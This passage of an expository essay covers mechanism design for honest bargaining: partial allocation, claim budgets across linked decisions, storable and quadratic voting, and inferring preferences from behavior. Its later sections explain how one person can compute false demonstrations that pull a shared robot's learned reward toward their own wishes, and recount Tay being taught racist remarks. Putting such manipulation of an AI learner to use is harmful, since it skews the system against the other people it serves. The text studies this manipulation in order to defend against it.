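where x* is the Nash allocation, x*₋ᵢ is the Nash allocation without i, and the sums cover everyone else. The bracket measures how much i's presence costs the others. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, a standard design for keeping bidders honest, charges each bidder the same kind of cost in money.

The argument requires that a fraction f of a bundle be worth a fraction f of its utility, which is false for a risk-averse party. The arbitrator can avoid this problem by letting each party keep its whole bundle with probability f and otherwise giving it nothing. In the earlier division of one unit, A has utility √x and B is risk-neutral. If A is honest, it gets a third of the unit with probability 2/3, for an expected utility of 0.385. If A claims to be risk-neutral, it gets half the unit with probability 1/2, for an expected utility of 0.354.

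Lying no longer helps the liar, but this safeguard does more harm than the lying it prevents. B also ends up with 0.385. Under the plain Nash rule with risk-loving claims banned, their lies lead to an even split, which gives A 0.71 and B 0.5.

### When withholding is worth its cost

Cole and colleagues prove that every party gets at least 1/e, or about 0.368, of the utility it would have in the Nash allocation. The proof uses the same inequality as the limit of 2 on gains from lying, which here implies that one party's departure raises the product of the others' utilities by a factor of less than e. The guaranteed fraction is 1/2 for two parties and 4/9 for three, and it falls toward 1/e as the group grows. The worst case is a single good that everyone wants, where the mechanism wastes half of the good with two parties and about 63 percent with a large group.

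No strategyproof rule can do much better. Suppose two parties are dividing many ordinary items and two special items, one special to each party. Each party values its special item at 1 and all the ordinary items together at 1. The Nash allocation gives each party its special item and half the ordinary ones, which are worth 1.5 to that party in total.

If one party claims to value every item equally, the Nash allocation gives it everything except the other party's special item. A rule that guarantees each party a fraction r of its Nash utility must therefore give the lying party about a fraction r of those items, and the false report does not identify which of them is special to that party. By its true values, the lying party receives about 2r. To keep both parties honest, the rule must give each at least 2r for an honest report, but no allocation gives both more than 1.5, so r is at most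 3/4. For n parties, r is at most (n + 1)/(2n). This bound approaches 1/2 as n grows, so no strategyproof rule can guarantee a fixed fraction above 1/2 for every number of parties.

Even with a guarantee relative to the Nash allocation, the parties might be better off with a simpler rule. Suppose there are two parties and each values having everything at 1. Partial allocation gives each of them the product of their Nash utilities. Tossing a coin for everything gives each of them 0.5 on average, so both do better with the coin toss if that product is below 0.5.

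| A's values (boat, cabin) | B's values (boat, cabin) | Nash allocation | Partial allocation, each | Coin toss for everything, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.5 |

Partial allocation is therefore better for both parties only if the product of their Nash utilities is above 1/2, which requires them to want fairly different things.

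*Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2018) combines the two approaches. Its lottery picks one of two parties at random to take its favorite half of the items and leaves the rest to the other. When each party's values add up to 1, using this lottery half the time and partial allocation the rest of the time guarantees at least 62 percent of the highest possible total utility, compared with 50 percent for the lottery alone.

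When many parties compete for few goods, much less needs to go to waste. Another mechanism by Cole and colleagues gives each party one unit of play money. It then raises the prices of oversubscribed goods until every party can spend its whole budget on a single good that offers it the best value. If every good would cost at least k units in an ordinary market with these budgets, each party gets at least k/(k + 1) of its Nash utility, or about 91 percent when k = 10. The researchers suggest the mechanism for cases like the Czech privatization of the early 1990s, in which citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms.

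### Assigning houses without leaving any empty

Withholding is unacceptable if it leaves people homeless while houses stand empty. Abebe and colleagues therefore use a chance of getting a random house as the penalty for claims. Their mechanism assigns n houses to n people as follows.

1. Choose half of the people at random.
2. Run partial allocation among them, treating shares of a house as probabilities and counting only what each person gains over a random house.
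3. Give each of them half of the resulting probabilities, and fill the rest of their probability with a random house.
4. Repeat with the remaining people and the remaining probabilities. When fewer than four people are left, assign what remains at random.

Sampling half of the people leaves enough houses for the penalties. With 100 people and 100 houses, the first round includes 50 people. Half of each house covers their reduced partial allocations, which leaves the equivalent of 50 houses for the random part. Each of the 50 people needs at most 0.82 of a house from this reserve, so together they need at most 41 houses.

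Honesty remains the best strategy because a person's report has no effect until that person is chosen, and then it affects only their own partial allocation, at half scale.

Abebe and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only people's rankings can leave someone with as little as 1/(n − 1) of their Nash utility. Suppose person 1 wants only one particular house, and 99 others slightly prefer it to a second house. If people choose in a random order, whoever goes first takes person 1's favorite, so person 1 has a 1 percent chance of getting it. The Nash solution gives it to person 1 almost certainly.

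Their own guarantee is 1/(4eρ). The sampling and the half scale each contribute a factor of 1/2, and partial allocation contributes 1/e. The factor ρ accounts for the fact that a person can do worse under the Nash rule when competitors leave. It can grow with the number of people, n, but more slowly than any positive power of n, and it never exceeded 1 in the researchers' experiments. At ρ = 1, the guarantee is about 9 percent of Nash utility. This is better than the limit for rankings only if there are at least 12 people, so the mechanism makes most sense for large groups.

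### Decisions from which nobody can be excluded

Partial allocation penalizes each party separately. Cole and colleagues point out that the method works for any set of outcomes in which the arbitrator can reduce one party's share without changing anyone else's. Some shared decisions meet this condition because the arbitrator can exclude people.

In the earlier budget example with six residents, resident 4 gained by leaving the pool off their ballot and letting others pay for it. Suppose the city can bar each resident from all the facilities on some days. Partial allocation would give an honest resident 4 access on 90 percent of days, for a utility of 0.45. Omitting the pool would leave the others worse off, so resident 4 would get access on only 40 percent of days, for a utility of 0.33.

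A milder penalty is to bar people only from what they claim not to want. Bei, Lu and Suksompong (2021), in *Truthful Cake Sharing*, consider a group that can book a hall for a limited number of hours, where each member can use only some of them. The *leximin* rule makes the worst-off member as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. It is strategyproof if the group can keep members out during hours they said did not suit them. The Nash rule is strategyproof under this condition for two members, but not in general. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin report the same contrast between the two rules for lotteries over shared outcomes.

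Even with such barriers, strategyproofness limits how fair a rule can be. If two members can book half of the available hours, the leximin rule guarantees each of them at least a third of the hours that suit them. No strategyproof rule can guarantee more unless it depends on when in the week the hours fall. Bei and colleagues prove that without barriers, no rule that disregards this timing can be both efficient and strategyproof and also guarantee every member a fixed positive fraction of their suitable hours.

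A treaty, a tariff or a choice of restaurant applies to every party, so an arbitrator can't withhold it from just one. The arbitrator could threaten a chance of no deal, but that would penalize everyone at once. In the siblings' case, A keeps 1/2 and B keeps 3/4, and a single chance of no deal can't impose both penalties. Gibbard's 1978 theorem also covers lotteries that include no deal, so if parties may have any preferences over the outcomes, the threat can't produce a strategyproof rule outside the limited class he described. Börgers and Postl's method is more promising for these decisions because it lowers the chance of one party's favorite without making the other party worse off, though it makes honesty in each party's interest only on average.

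### Committing to waste

An arbitrator who withholds goods must not give them back later. In the siblings' case, the boat is idle for half the year and the cabin for a quarter, and both siblings would gain by sharing the idle days. If they expect the arbitrator to return the withheld days to whoever lost them, they face the plain Nash rule again, and B's false claim about the boat becomes profitable. Renting the idle days to a stranger avoids this problem only if neither sibling benefits from the rent.

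Commitment is easier when unused goods expire. Cole and colleagues have in mind teams that share a company's computers, where the operator can penalize a team by giving it poorer service. An unused hour of computing time can't be handed back later. Commitment is harder with houses, because people who get a random one as a penalty may swap afterward. Each swap helps those who make it, but people who expect to swap fear the penalty less.

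A random dictatorship does not have this problem after the draw. The winner has its favorite outcome and no reason to renegotiate, so the arbitrator only needs to run a draw that everyone trusts. Before the draw, however, the parties may prefer to settle privately on a compromise. If several compromises are available, the draw becomes the disagreement point of a new bargain, in which the parties can again gain by misstating their utilities.

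## Giving each party a budget of claims across many decisions

Withholding goods keeps parties honest by making them give something up for each claim. When the same parties face many decisions, an arbitrator can do this without wasting goods by limiting how often each party may say that it cares strongly.

### A hundred bookings

Suppose A and B own a theater together and disagree about each of 100 bookings. Getting its way is worth 3 to a party that cares strongly about a booking and 1 to a party that cares weakly. Each party is equally likely to care strongly or weakly, independently of the other party and of the other bookings, and only the party itself knows which. Ideally, the party that cares more would get its way, and a coin flip would settle the bookings they care about equally. Each party would then get 1.25 per booking on average.

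If the arbitrator decides each booking separately, both parties always say "strong", since this can only improve their chances. A coin toss then decides every booking, and each party gets 1.0.

Now suppose each party may say "strong" only 50 times. A strong claim raises a party's chance of winning from 0 to 1/2 if the other party also makes one, and from 1/2 to 1 if it doesn't. Either way, the expected gain is half the booking's value, so a claim is worth 1.5 if the party cares strongly and 0.5 if it cares weakly. Each party should therefore use its claims on the bookings it cares about most.

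Some false claims remain. A party that cares strongly about 54 bookings has to call four of them weak, and one that cares strongly about 46 has four claims left over for weak ones. The number a party cares strongly about differs from 50 by about four on average, which reduces each party's average from 1.25 to about 1.23. With two bookings and one strong claim each, the average is 1.125, so even the smallest budget achieves half of the possible gain. A party never expects less than it would get from the coin, whatever its pattern of strong and weak bookings.

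### The general mechanism

Jackson and Sonnenschein extended this idea to almost any kind of group decision in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005, published in *Econometrica* in 2007). The arbitrator first chooses an ex ante efficient rule for a single decision. Each party then reports a utility function for each of K similar decisions, and its reports must match the known frequencies of its preferences. If a party has a certain utility function a fifth of the time, it must report that function in a fifth of the decisions. The arbitrator applies the rule to each decision as if the reports were true.

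The budget prevents a party from exaggerating on every decision, but the party could still shuffle its reports, claiming a strong preference where its preference is weak and a weak one where it is strong. Shuffling gains the party nothing, because the chosen rule is ex ante efficient. Shuffling doesn't change how often the party makes each report, so the other parties do as well on average as before. If it made the shuffling party better off, a rule with the same shuffle built in would help that party without hurting the others, so the original rule would not be ex ante efficient.

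The same method works for the trades that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied, in which no rule for a single sale can ensure honest reports, voluntary participation and efficient outcomes in every case without a subsidy. In one of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, the seller's value for each object is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the seller must report each value for exactly a fifth of the objects. An unlucky seller might value every object at 0.7 or more and lose by taking part, so Jackson and Sonnenschein let either party cancel all the trades after seeing the results. If a party could cancel individual trades, it could sometimes profit by lying about some objects and then rejecting the trades that turned out badly.

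Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, identified exactly which rules an arbitrator can approximate with budgets of claims. They are the rules under which no party could gain on average by shuffling its reports. These are also the rules that suitable payments could make Bayesian incentive compatible in a single decision.

Under the Nash solution, a budget of claims does not always make honesty the best strategy. Suppose A repeatedly divides one unit with a risk-neutral B, and A is cautious half the time, with utility √x for a share x, and risk-neutral the other half. The Nash solution gives A a third when A is cautious and half when A is risk-neutral. A can swap the two reports without exceeding the budget, because each is still made half the time. The swap gains A 0.13 in the cautious case and loses 0.17 in the other, so honesty is better. But if the unit is worth twice as much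 to A in the cautious case, the swap gains 0.26 and still loses only 0.17. The doubling changes A's total utility across the decisions, which A wants to maximize, but it does not change the Nash solution, which does not depend on the unit of a utility function. An arbitrator who links decisions may therefore have to replace the Nash solution with a rule that maximizes a weighted sum of utilities.

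### What a party can gain by knowing the others' preferences

In the theater example, a strong claim is worth the same to A whether or not B makes one. So a liar who knows all of B's preferences, like the one in Armstrong's argument, gains nothing from that knowledge. This holds only if the parties always disagree. If A knows that B also wants a certain musical, A can report only a weak preference for it, get it anyway, and use the strong claim on another decision.

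*Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions* (Hortala-Vallve, 2007) proves that, for any finite number of decisions between two options, no strategyproof rule can respond to strength of preference if it must choose an option whenever everyone prefers it. When parties sometimes agree, the budget therefore makes honesty best only on average, given what each party believes about the others.

An example from Ball and Kattwinkel shows that those beliefs matter less with a budget than without one. Two people vote left, center or right on many issues. A left vote and a right vote cancel out and produce the center policy, and so do two center votes. If the first person wants a center policy but expects the second to vote right, the first does better by voting left. Now suppose a budget requires each person to cast a third of their votes for each position. The first person knows that the second's votes will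 be evenly divided, even if the second's opinions are not. Unless the first can guess which issues will get the right votes, voting honestly for the center is best.

### How fast the errors disappear

Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that as the number of decisions grows, each party's average utility in every equilibrium approaches what the chosen rule would give it if everyone were honest. A party can also secure this amount by being as truthful as its budget allows, even if the others don't play an equilibrium. With K decisions, the share in which the budget forces a party to lie shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many decisions.

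Jackson and Sonnenschein's original theorem overstated how truthful the parties would be. It described an equilibrium in which each party lies in as few decisions as the budget permits. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) showed that such an equilibrium need not exist when there are three or more possible preferences.

Suppose an employee must request one morning, one afternoon and one night shift over three days, and wants mornings on Monday and Tuesday and an afternoon on Wednesday. Requesting the night shift on Tuesday would satisfy the budget with one lie. But if the employee would hate working Tuesday night, they may prefer to request the afternoon on Tuesday and the night shift on Wednesday, which takes two lies. Ball and colleagues proved that, with m possible preferences, a party needs at most m − 1 times as many lies as the budget makes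 unavoidable. The share of decisions involving lies therefore still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows, and the main result holds. With only two possible preferences, as in the theater example, no extra lies are needed.

Ball and Kattwinkel later put a number on the remaining errors. If party i has m_i possible preferences, the expected share of decisions that differ from those of the chosen rule is at most

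(1/(2√K)) × Σ (m_i − 1)^(3/2),

where the sum covers all parties. One of their examples is a regulator who limits how often a doctor may prescribe opioids. If the doctor has 100 patients who either need the drug or don't, at most five of them are expected to get the wrong treatment. The formula favors coarse categories. An arbitrator who distinguishes ten levels of intensity needs 729 times as many decisions for the same guarantee as one who distinguishes only "strong" and "weak".

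*A note on linked bargaining* describes a mechanism for two-party bargaining that permits a slightly richer set of reports. Under this mechanism, the losses shrink exponentially as K grows, instead of in proportion to a power of K.

### An experiment with budgets

Engelmann and Grimm (2008), in *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences*, tested a game almost identical to the theater example. Two players always disagreed about a project, and getting their way was worth either 30 or 60 pence, with equal probability. Each of the 148 participants played 40 rounds.

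One group of 24 people played against randomly chosen opponents and could say anything. They overwhelmingly exaggerated, as theory predicts. Each player earns about 17 percent more when both are honest than when both always exaggerate, but a player facing an honest opponent earns about 29 percent more by exaggerating than by being honest. Another 24 people also played against random opponents but could make at most 20 strong claims in the 40 rounds. With this budget, they achieved nearly all the possible gains.

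The researchers also examined whether players would develop budgets on their own. In one version, the same pairs stayed together for all 40 rounds and could see each other's past claims, so either player could punish a partner who said "strong" too often. This did not significantly increase honesty, and neither did letting players build a reputation in groups of four. Honesty rose significantly only when players could choose their partners. Engelmann and Grimm think the main obstacle was coordination, since both partners had to see how restraint could benefit them and settle on the same unspoken budget.

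The experiment's conditions favored budgets in one respect, because the players' preferences actually followed the frequencies the experimenters used to set the budget, and everyone knew it.

### Votes and currencies that parties can save

Other methods let each party decide how to divide a fixed budget among decisions. Under *storable votes*, devised by the economist Alessandra Casella, each voter gets one vote per decision and may save it for later. Suppose three members of a committee mildly favor a proposal and two strongly oppose it. If each opponent has saved a vote, they win four to three. In *Minorities and Storable Votes* (2005), Casella, Palfrey and Riezman conclude that such a system could give minorities more power without reducing the total benefit to the group.

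Deciding when to spend a stored vote is hard because it depends on what decisions will come up later and what the others have saved. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) tested storable votes in the laboratory to see whether this difficulty would spoil them. According to Engelmann and Grimm, the total benefit was very close to what theory predicts for players who solve the problem perfectly. Jackson and Sonnenschein's budget is easier to use. In a longer version of their paper (2004), they compare it to giving each voter a set of votes of different strengths and requiring them to use exactly one on each decision, so nobody can pile up votes.

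*Quadratic voting* lets people buy several votes on one decision at a cost equal to the square of the number of votes. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so each additional vote costs 2 credits more than the one before. If each vote is equally likely to change the result, someone who cares three times as much about one decision as about another does best to buy three times as many votes on it. If every vote cost the same, they would do best to spend all their credits on the decision they care about most.

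*One Man, One Bid* (2016) analyzes a version that relies on monetary payments, with each voter getting back the average of what the others paid. With many voters, this comes close to the highest possible total utility, and everyone does better than under majority voting.

Hortala-Vallve's formula works like quadratic voting with a fixed budget of credits. It scales each party's declared values so that their squares add up to 1, and each option's chance of winning rises steadily with the votes for it. The formula is strategyproof, and the arbitrator doesn't need to know how often anyone cares strongly. But it must allow for a party putting all its votes on one decision, so votes spread over 100 decisions have little effect. In the theater example, the party that cares more about a booking would win it only 52 percent of the time, and each party would get 1.01 on average, barely more than with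 the coin. The formula also leaves some chance of an outcome that nobody wants.

An *artificial currency* suits cases where a scarce resource, such as time on a laboratory instrument, is allocated repeatedly. Each party gets credits that are worthless elsewhere and bids them for each slot. A team that needs the instrument twice a year can bid half its credits each time, while one that needs it every week has to bid much less. Nobody has to decide in advance how often each team may claim an urgent need. Ball and Kattwinkel cite a 2021 result by Gorokh and colleagues that such currencies can approximate what an arbitrator could do with real money, with errors that depend on the number of rounds.

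*A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (2026) studies repeated auctions in which the winner pays its own bid in virtual money. The *price of anarchy* is the best achievable result divided by the result in the worst equilibrium, so the bound means that strategic bidding preserves at least about 78 percent of the best result. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) shows that selling goods separately for such a currency achieves at least a constant fraction of the best possible consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay.

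### If the budget is wrong

Suppose A actually cares strongly about 80 of the 100 bookings and B about 50. The table shows what each gets per booking on average.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for everything | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 50 strong claims each | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| 80 strong claims for A, 50 for B | 1.85 | 0.95 |

If the arbitrator wrongly assumes that A cares strongly only half the time, A loses 0.45 per booking compared with a budget that fits its true preferences, and B gains 0.30. If A instead cares strongly about only 20 bookings, a budget of 50 raises A's average from 0.65 to 0.80 and reduces B's from 1.55 to 1.25. An error in the budget therefore hurts a party that cares more often than the arbitrator assumed and helps one that cares less often.

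This gives the parties something new to lie about, which is how many bookings they care strongly about. If A cares strongly about 50 bookings but persuades the arbitrator that the number is 80, A's average rises from 1.25 to 1.40 and B's falls to 0.95. If both parties convince the arbitrator that they care strongly about everything, they do no better than they would by tossing a coin. Engelmann and Grimm point out that this incentive to exaggerate makes it hard for parties to agree on budgets.

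Letting a party's claims fall anywhere within a range doesn't solve the problem, Ball and Kattwinkel note, because the party would go to the end that suits it. They also consider estimating the frequencies from a sample of decisions in which reports have no effect, but a party that knows how the arbitrator will use the sample would lie there too. They prove that no way of linking decisions can achieve the same rule for a range of possible frequencies, unless the rule always gives a party its favorite among the results it could get by changing its report. Small errors do only limited damage. In the opioid example, if the doctor has many patients, a quota one percentage point too low leads to the wrong treatment for less than 2 percent of them. A range can work if the arbitrator can pay the parties. Under the scheme in Zhu's *Repeated Resource Allocation* (2021), each party's average claims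 need only stay within a plausible interval, and the arbitrator pays the parties to be honest within it.

### Linked decisions, agendas and alliances

The theater example also assumes that each party's feelings about one booking are independent of its feelings about the others. If A's and B's feelings each last for ten bookings, 100 bookings amount to only ten independent ones, and each party's average falls to about 1.19. If A and B always care strongly about the same bookings, their claims cancel out and a budget gives them no more than the coin flip, because neither has anything to concede in return for what it wants.

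A budget of claims also works less well when stakes are unequal. Suppose one booking is worth 200 to each party, about as much as the other 99 together. Both will spend a strong claim on it, so a coin toss will decide about half the total value. A currency works better because a party can bid most of its credits on that booking and accept losses on others. When decisions are spread over time, parties who discount the future also give later decisions less weight, so fewer effectively count.

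A party that controls the agenda can make its opponent waste claims. Suppose A proposes another 100 bookings that don't matter to A but that B strongly opposes, and the arbitrator doubles both budgets to 100. A can now claim to care strongly about every original booking, while B has 100 claims to cover 150 bookings. If B spreads its claims evenly over them, A gets about 1.67 per original booking and B gets 0.50. B also loses some of the new bookings. The arbitrator therefore has to control the list of decisions, just as someone neutral has to control the list of options in fallback bargaining.

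With three or more parties, some may coordinate their claims against another. Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism checks for this. If B and C each say "strong" half the time and act independently, both should say it in about a quarter of the decisions in which A does. If the actual share is very different, the arbitrator replaces their claims with random ones. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that with this check, the most a coalition's members can gain approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

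*Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025) does not require the arbitrator to know the frequencies, because each party reports its own at the start. In a three-party example without payments, each honest party can secure about 3.67, 3.17 and 2.67 per round, respectively, in the long run, even if the other two conspire to harm it. If all the reported frequencies match those assumed in the example, the guarantees rise to 3.79, 3.26 and 2.79. Doing without payments causes some loss in the early rounds, but the total loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

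### Equal budgets and fairness

Even an arbitrator who knew how often each party cared strongly about a booking would have to decide whether to match budgets to those frequencies. In the table, giving A 80 claims and B 50 produces the highest total, 2.80 per booking against 2.65 with equal budgets. But it leaves B worse off than the coin would, only because A cares strongly about more bookings. B would therefore have reason to refuse. Equal budgets leave both parties better off than the coin, but A then has to treat 30 bookings it cares strongly about as if they hardly mattered.

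The total of 2.80 is also meaningful only if a utility of 3 for A is comparable to a utility of 3 for B, which the parties' choices can't show. If each booking were worth 30 or 10 to A instead of 3 or 1, A would spend its claims in the same way. Hortala-Vallve proved that under every strategyproof way of linking decisions between two options, the result can depend only on how much a party cares about one decision relative to another. The arbitrator could therefore get the same result by giving each party one divisible point to distribute.

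A budget of claims can show which bookings matter most to A, but not whether the theater matters more to A than to B. Equal budgets give the two owners equal influence even if A's livelihood depends on the theater and B owns half of it as a hobby. An arbitrator who thinks A should have more say has to justify this with other evidence, such as the owners' incomes.

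## Inferring preferences from behavior instead of declarations

Behavior, like income, is evidence that doesn't depend on the owners' claims. A union that has gone without pay for a month gives better evidence that it can withstand a long strike than one that only claims it can, because making the claim requires no sacrifice. But behavior is better evidence than words only to the extent that the party loses something by faking it. A party will still fake a preference if it expects to gain more from the resulting decision than it loses by faking.

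### How a learner infers a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a method for inferring preferences from behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for the behavior that earns the most reward. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) defines the inverse problem as recovering someone's reward function from demonstrations of their behavior. A typical method has four steps.

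1. List the situations the person can be in, the actions available in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each next situation.
2. Assume a link between reward and behavior, for example that the person always acts in the best way, or that they choose better actions more often than worse ones.
3. Record what the person does.
4. Search for a reward function that would make this behavior the best available, or the most probable.

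If a driver regularly takes a river road that is ten minutes slower than the highway, the learner infers that something about the river road is worth at least ten minutes to that driver. A robot can then use the inferred rewards to choose its actions, including in situations the person never demonstrated.

Many learning algorithms simplify the search by representing behavior with a few *features*, such as hours spent in the garden, and treating the reward as a weighted sum of them. In one widely used version, the weights that make the demonstrations most probable are the ones that lead the robot to reproduce the demonstrations' average features, which is called *feature matching*.

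### How one person can pull the robot toward their own wishes

An *assistance game* is a model in which a robot helps a person without initially knowing that person's reward function. With one person, both sides want the robot to learn the true reward function. Fickinger and colleagues extended the model to several people with different rewards and called it a *multi-principal assistance game*. In the version they analyze, each person gives a demonstration, and the robot then tries to maximize the sum of everyone's rewards. This gives each person a reason to mislead the robot, and Gibbard's 1978 theorem applies because a demonstration is a move in a game like any other.

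Suppose two residents show a robot how to divide ten hours of work between a kitchen and a garden, and the robot matches the average of their demonstrations. Resident A spends eight hours in the kitchen and two in the garden. Resident B wants the robot to spend five hours on each. If B demonstrates this honestly, the robot spends 6.5 hours in the kitchen. If B instead demonstrates two hours in the kitchen and eight in the garden, the robot spends five hours on each, as B wants.

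In general, with N people, a strategic person i should aim for a demonstration whose features equal

N × (the features i wants from the robot) − (the sum of the features in everyone else's demonstrations).

B may be unable to reach this target. If ten residents share the robot and the other nine each spend eight hours in the kitchen, B would have to spend minus 22 hours there to reach it. The best B can do is avoid the kitchen completely, which reduces the robot's time there from 7.7 hours to 7.2. A single liar therefore has less influence in a larger group.

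Fickinger and colleagues showed that such lies can be computed in realistic settings, although researchers had hoped this would be too hard. The liar chooses how often to be in each situation and take each action, within the limits on how one situation can lead to another, to minimize the squared distance from the target. This is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger.

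In an earlier version of the paper, Fickinger and colleagues tried this on a small grid that two simulated people crossed in 40 steps. The strategic person did best by demonstrating honestly against one partner, but a false demonstration was better against a partner with different tastes. The liar therefore needs to know roughly what the other person will do, as Armstrong's liar did. The calculation finds the demonstration that brings the average features closest to the liar's wishes, which approximates the one that gives the liar the highest reward.

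### Making false demonstrations expensive

So far, the demonstrations have mattered only through their effect on the robot. The remedy that Fickinger and colleagues propose is to learn from work whose results matter to the person doing it. Person i then chooses a demonstration to maximize

β × (i's reward from the demonstration itself) + (i's expected reward from the robot's later action).

The number β is the weight of the person's own work relative to the robot's. A declaration has a β of zero. If β is large enough, a person loses more by giving a false demonstration than they could gain from it.

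Suppose the people in an office buy their own lunches for a while, and an AI system then uses their purchases to choose one shared lunch. Each person's reward from a dish is a whole number from 0 to M, and rewards from the personal lunches are weighted by β relative to the shared lunch. Someone who buys anything but a favorite dish loses at least 1 each time, so the weighted loss is at least β. The most they can gain is M, by changing the shared lunch from a dish worth 0 to one worth M. If β is greater than M, honesty is therefore the best choice whatever the others do and however the system turns purchases into a decision. With M = 10, it is enough for each person to buy the same dish 11 times for every shared lunch.

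This bound covers a single decision by the system. If one false demonstration can influence T decisions in a row, the gain can be as high as T × M, and β has to exceed that instead.

When rewards need not be whole numbers, a person can lose less than 1 in reward by lying. If γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best, the bound for a single decision is M/γ. A person who values curry at 10 and soup at 9.9 loses only 0.1 by buying soup, so β must be above 100 to rule out every lie. People who are nearly indifferent between two options are the hardest to keep honest, though they also care the least which one they get.

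Unlike withholding goods, this penalty does not harm honest parties, because they do the work they would have done anyway. It also works without prices, payments or knowledge of how often each party cares strongly.

Fickinger and colleagues give an example of what happens below the bound. Three voters choose among three options, the option with the most votes wins, and a random draw breaks ties. Each voter's utilities for the options add up to 1. Lying can help a voter only when the other two split their votes between that voter's second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, which gives the voter an average utility of 1/3, while a vote for the second choice makes that option win.

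If votes have no direct consequences, a voter in this situation gains by lying whenever the second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true of 1/3 of all possible utility functions. If each voter also receives the option they vote for, with a β of 1, a voter with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gets 0.5 + 0.33 from honesty and 0.4 + 0.4 from lying, so honesty is better. A voter with utilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 would still do better by lying. The share of utility functions for which lying is better falls to 1/9, and for any β it is 1/(3 + 6β).

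| Weight of the voter's own action (β) | Share of utility functions that are manipulable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 27.8% |
| 1 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

### When the later decision matters more

The remedy works worst where a party has most to gain from the AI system's decision. Suppose a household shows a robot how it likes the chores done, the robot then does them for ten years, and a week of chores matters equally whoever does them. With M = 10, the household's own work must count more than ten times as much as the robot's to meet even the single-decision bound, so the household would have to demonstrate for over a hundred years. After one week of demonstrations, β is about 1/520, which in the voting example would reduce the manipulable share only from 33.3 to 33.2 percent.

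Fickinger and colleagues call a setting *collegial* if people obtain a large enough part of their rewards through their own actions. A system can meet this condition if it assists people who continue to do most of the work, but not if it watches briefly and then takes over, or if it infers from everyday purchases how to settle an inheritance or a treaty.

The bound covers the worst case, and a well-chosen rule can make each lie less useful. In the earlier version of the paper, Fickinger and colleagues let each person act T times, count the person's most frequent action as their vote, and carry out the winning action once. A person can change their vote only by acting falsely in about half the rounds. If no reward is above C and everyone's best option beats their next best by more than ε, honest voting is the best strategy when T is greater than 2C/ε. With C = 10 and ε = 1, 21 rounds are enough.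 This guarantee still depends on the robot acting only once.

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, is at the other extreme. It was meant to learn from its conversations, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. People with anonymous accounts risked almost nothing by sending it offensive messages. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where the same messages could have damaged their reputations.

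### What honest behavior leaves out

An arbitrator may not learn enough from even honest behavior to find a good compromise. Suppose two people have utilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6) for three options. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it when acting alone. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because each person keeps choosing their favorite.

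Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose letting people act in turn and carrying out an action only if that person has not chosen it before. In each round there is also some chance that the robot stops and picks an option at random, so people do best to take their favorites early, which reveals their rankings. The robot gives an option one point for each person who ranks it first, half a point for each who ranks it second and a third of a point for each who ranks it third, and draws the final option with probability proportional to its points. With M options, the total utility is within a factor on the order of √(M log M) of the best possible. But in the example with three options, the compromise gets 1 point and each of the others gets 4/3, so the robot is least likely to draw the compromise.

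The Nash solution also depends on attitudes to risk. Lazzati and Metelli proved that when the result of every action is certain, a person's attitude to risk doesn't affect which behavior is best. A cautious person and a bold one both prefer a larger share to a smaller one, so an arbitrator who watches only riskless choices can't tell them apart. A cautious party could therefore behave honestly for years and still claim to be risk-neutral when the bargaining starts.

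Some learners instead infer how strongly someone prefers an option from how consistently they choose it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines a common model of how people compare two stretches of behavior. Under this model, someone who prefers one option 73 percent of the time values it 1 unit more than the other, and someone who prefers it 95 percent of the time values it about 3 units more. Knox and colleagues proved that this model may fail to identify the reward function if people always make the same choice between the same two options. The method is also a poor safeguard, because a party can appear to care intensely by choosing its favorite every time, without giving anything up.

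Choices that do involve risk help, but many utility functions can fit the same choice. If a person takes 50 euros for certain over an even chance of 150 euros or nothing, that shows only that 50 euros is worth more than half as much to them as 150 euros. Lazzati and Metelli show that a utility function that fits all of someone's observed behavior can still mispredict what they do when the odds or the rewards change. Observing the same person in several environments narrows the possibilities. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) explains that opponents create a similar problem, because watching someone repeatedly face an opponent with a fixed strategy reveals their preferences only in that interaction. A negotiator who gives way to a stubborn opponent may want the disputed item just as much as one who holds out against a weak opponent.

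Wealth affects both how people behave and how easily they can fake that behavior. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, most people would take a safe 50 euros if they had nothing, but might gamble for 150 if they already had 1,000. An arbitrator who ignores wealth will mistake its effects for differences in character. A union with a large strike fund can also stay out for a month more easily than a poor one, so a month-long strike is weaker evidence that the richer union doesn't much mind disagreement.

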